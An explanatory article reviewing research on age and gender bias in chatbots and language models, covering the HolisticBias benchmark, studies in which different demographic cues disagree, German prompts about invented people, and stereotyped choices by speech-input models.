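A persona that doesn't mention gender, such as "I like dogs", might have worked as well as "I am a woman". The study included no such personas, so it can't show whether stating a gender had any effect of its own. It also had no personas based on age.

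### Sixty ways to state an age

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduced HolisticBias, a much larger set of about 460,000 test sentences. It combines 594 descriptions of people with nouns such as "grandma" and "guy" and with 26 sentence patterns, such as "Hi! I'm" and "I have a friend who is".

Sixty of the descriptions concern age, including "teenage", "middle-aged", "elderly", "centenarian" and exact ages from 20 to 95 in steps of five. Age 40 counts as young, and nearly half of the sixty are in a group labelled "old", which begins at 65 and also contains "retired", "spry" and "young-at-heart".

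HolisticBias combines every description with every noun, so some of its speakers are teenage grandmothers or 85-year-old boys. A chatbot's confused reply to an 85-year-old boy isn't a sign of prejudice against old people.

Smith and colleagues compared replies using a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply has each of 217 styles, such as "sympathetic" or "curious". For each style, they calculated how much the average probability varies between descriptions. If replies to "young" people had a 1% probability of sounding sympathetic and replies to "elderly" people 5%, the variance would be 0.02², or 0.0004. They added up the variances for all styles and multiplied the sum by 1,000, so this style would add 0.4 to the total.

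| Kind of description | DialoGPT | BlenderBot 2.0 (largest version) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability and ability | 3.81 | 9.59 |
| Gender and sex | 2.61 | 7.47 |
| Made-up words | 2.11 | 5.46 |
| Age | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Nationality | 3.44 | 3.74 |

Age had one of the lowest scores of the 13 kinds of description. BlenderBot 2.0's style even varied less between ages than between nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle".

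This is only partly reassuring, because many of the age descriptions are exact adult ages, and there is little reason for a chatbot's replies to differ between them. If a chatbot patronised only people who called themselves "elderly", its replies to the other 59 descriptions would largely hide the problem. The score can also show only that replies varied, not whether older people got worse replies than younger ones.

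BlenderBot 2.0 repeated the test sentence word for word in 17% of its replies, which makes the comparison less informative.

The clearest problem with age was in a safety classifier. Smith and colleagues had it rate the test sentences themselves, including ones beginning "I love". On average, it gave sentences about "old" people about a 25% probability of being offensive, compared with 75% for "eighty-something" people and over 99% for people "in a midlife crisis". The average for people with a PhD was at most 2.5%. A chatbot with this filter might treat a message as offensive because the user says she loves her eighty-something friends.

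### Models that had learned from ConvAI2 or Wizard

These tests are most relevant to the dialogue datasets when the chatbot was trained on one of them. ConvAI2 extends PersonaChat, so the table combines the two.

| Study | Model | ConvAI2 or PersonaChat | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Retrieval and generative models | No | No |
| Smith and Williams | BlenderBot | Yes | Yes |
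| Smith and Williams | DialoGPT | Yes | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | BlenderBot | Yes | Yes |
| Sheng and colleagues | DialoGPT | Yes | No |
| Smith and colleagues | BlenderBot 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | DialoGPT | Yes | No |

(Sheng and colleagues name only Blended Skill Talk as BlenderBot's training data, but Facebook's fine-tuning mix also included ConvAI2 and Wizard.)

DialoGPT is the most useful case because its fine-tuning added only one of these datasets. ConvAI2 has equal numbers of male and female words, yet the gender classifier scored 0.57 points above chance on the fine-tuned DialoGPT's conversations. The model may have learned gender associations from Reddit, or from differences in how ConvAI2's characters talk. The published results don't show whether ConvAI2 strengthened or weakened them, because they don't include the same test on DialoGPT before fine-tuning.

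### When two signs of the same gender disagree

The difference between names and nouns in 2021 was an early sign that conclusions about bias can depend on which demographic cue a test uses. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare several ways of signalling a user's gender or race. They tested GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

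The prompts asked for advice that should not depend on the user's gender. A user might describe a symptom and ask whether to see a doctor, what salary to request for a programming job, or whether an employer's refusal to pay overtime is legal. The researchers signalled gender with a first name, a direct statement such as "User is a female", or an earlier conversation by a real woman or man, taken from PRISM or the Community Alignment Dataset.

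In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least one cue favoured women and another favoured men, and the gap between the two was too large to be chance. For example, Llama recommended salaries 2.4% lower for women than for men with one cue, and 0.7% higher with another. For a $90,000 job, that would be about $2,200 less or $600 more.

The reversals are therefore real but small. Across all nine comparisons, the average result for women was between 2.4% below and 4.6% above the result for men. The small size of these differences is a more useful finding than their direction, because a researcher who tested only one cue might report a bias against women where another cue would show a bias against men.

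Tonneau and colleagues also calculated that, for gender, a single cue leads to a different conclusion from the majority of cues 22.6% of the time. They describe this as getting the direction wrong, but their count also includes cases where one cue showed no difference and most showed some. Names never disagreed with the majority, but this isn't strong evidence that they are the best cue, because three of the six or seven cues in each comparison were lists of names, which could easily make up most of a majority.

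Results disagreed more often when models were given earlier conversations. These conversations differ in topic as well as in the speaker's gender. Each dataset supplied only about a hundred conversations by women and a hundred by men, so a few unusual topics could affect the result. According to Tonneau and colleagues, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of such a conversation is an important predictor of the advice a model gives afterwards.

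The study doesn't test age, and it doesn't cover tone because models had to answer with one word or a number. The gender cues came from names and conversations of Black and White Americans, so some of the differences may also depend on race.

### The gender of invented people

A model can also show a gender preference when the prompt doesn't indicate gender. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* gave eight models six neutral German prompts to describe an invented person and collected about 2,000 descriptions from each model. Four models mostly invented women, and the other four mostly invented men.

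The German result is harder to interpret because the prompts used two neutral words for a human being, the grammatically feminine "die Person" and the masculine "der Mensch". The study reports how often the invented person's gender matched the word's grammatical gender. The last two columns show the share of women for each word, calculated from those figures on the assumption that half the prompts used each word.

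| Model | Women overall (%) | Gender matches the noun (%) | Women after "die Person" (%) | Women after "der Mensch" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93 | 53 | 96 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 77 | 98 | 44 |
| Euro | 70 | 57 | 77 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 80 | 94 | 34 |
| Uncensored | 38 | 79 | 67 | 9 |
| Sauerkraut | 29 | 56 | 35 | 23 |
| Occiglot | 29 | 66 | 45 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28 | 65 | 43 | 13 |

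GPT-4o mini generated mostly women after one word and mostly men after the other, so on this estimate it has no stable bias towards women. With either word, Claude 3 Haiku generated more women than men, and Sauerkraut, a model optimised for German, generated more men than women.

A model that invents many women can still assign them stereotyped roles. The researchers also used 457 prompts that mentioned a job, hobby or trait associated with one gender, such as work on a construction site. In each of the eight models, 58% to 68% of the invented people matched the gender stereotype. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

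### Old voices

Voice assistants may detect a user's age or gender without being told. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models that accept speech. Each model received a sentence spoken in an artificial voice and chose between continuations, including one that fit a stereotype of the speaker and one that contradicted it. An even split between those two would mean no overall preference. The age test compared younger and elderly men's voices.

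From the voice alone, most models were fairly balanced. When the prompt also stated the speaker's group, stereotypical choices rose by an average of 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for younger ones. The rise was 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. The researchers also checked whether the models could recognise an elderly voice, and the results for four of them differ widely:

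| Model | Elderly voices recognised (%) | Stereotypical choices from voice alone (%) | Stereotypical choices with age stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1 | 53.1 | 85.3 |
| Voxtral | 13.4 | 48.8 | 75.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0 | 44.3 | 54.2 |

Voxtral may have seemed fair partly because it recognised few elderly voices, as it chose many more stereotypes once the prompt stated the age. But Audio Flamingo 3 recognised none and stayed fairly balanced even with the age stated. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that, overall, the models may have seemed balanced because they made little use of a speaker's age or gender, not because they failed to detect it. MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, for example, recognised most elderly voices but hardly used that information until the prompt stated the age. A company that stores users' ages to improve its assistant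 could therefore make it more stereotyped.

The language model inside each system is a likelier source of the stereotypes than the sound of the voice. When the researchers gave the models a written transcript, the results were similar, and stating the speaker's group again increased stereotypical choices.

These results look much worse for age than those from HolisticBias, but the two tests measure different things. A chatbot can reply to old and young people in the same style and still pick a stereotype when it has to choose between fixed answers. If a model picks the stereotype 85% of the time in such a test, that doesn't mean 85% of its ordinary replies to old people are stereotyped.

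In another test in the study, the researchers described how a child and an adult like things explained, and asked each model to answer in the style that suited the speaker. When given speech instead of a transcript, the models shifted strongly towards the children's style, even for adults, so the shift had little to do with the speaker's actual age. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that training on spoken conversation favours a chatty tone, which resembles the style for children.

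### Why a male-skewed corpus can produce a female-skewed assistant

Claude 3 Haiku's 93% is hard to explain as a copy of the male share in its training data, unless that data was overwhelmingly about women. The web text samples that Derner and colleagues examined leaned male. But the German study didn't measure the training data of its eight models, so the explanations below are partly conjecture.

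Part of the answer is that a corpus's male share is an average over all its texts, while a chatbot responds to one prompt at a time. If a user mentions a sister, a competent model will write "she", even if the corpus rarely mentions sisters. The share matters more when a prompt doesn't indicate gender, but even then a single noun can change the result, as the German words did.

Instructions can also change a model's output without any new training. Sheng and colleagues found that adding one line of persona raised the share of BlenderBot's replies without gendered pronouns from 36% to over 90%. Companies give their assistants much longer instructions. Those instructions might affect the gender of invented people, but that is a guess, and they can't explain the German results if the researchers used the models without them.

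Later training can weaken an association that a model learned earlier. Smith and Williams fine-tuned BlenderBot on its own conversations after randomly replacing the opening names, and the classifier's excess over chance fell from 1.40 points to 0.15. With openings such as "I am an elderly woman", it fell only from 2.92 to 2.32, so the training had mostly broken the link with names rather than with gender in general.

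Training on human preferences might reverse a skew in a similar way. Suppose that after training on its original corpus, a model would make 70% of the people it invents men, and that later training quadrupled the odds of a woman. The ratio of women to men would change from 30:70 to 120:70, so 63% of the invented people would be women. This could happen without anyone intending it, if raters preferred stories that happened to have female characters.

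The German results only weakly support this idea. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which had extensive safety training, mostly invented women, while the model called Uncensored mostly invented men. But Mistral Nemo had also been further trained to follow instructions, and 72% of the people it invented were men. The models differ in too many other ways for comparing them to settle the question.

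A better test would compare the same model before and after its later training. Meta has released both versions of Llama 3.1, so researchers could have each version continue the same neutral story opening and count the female characters in each continuation.
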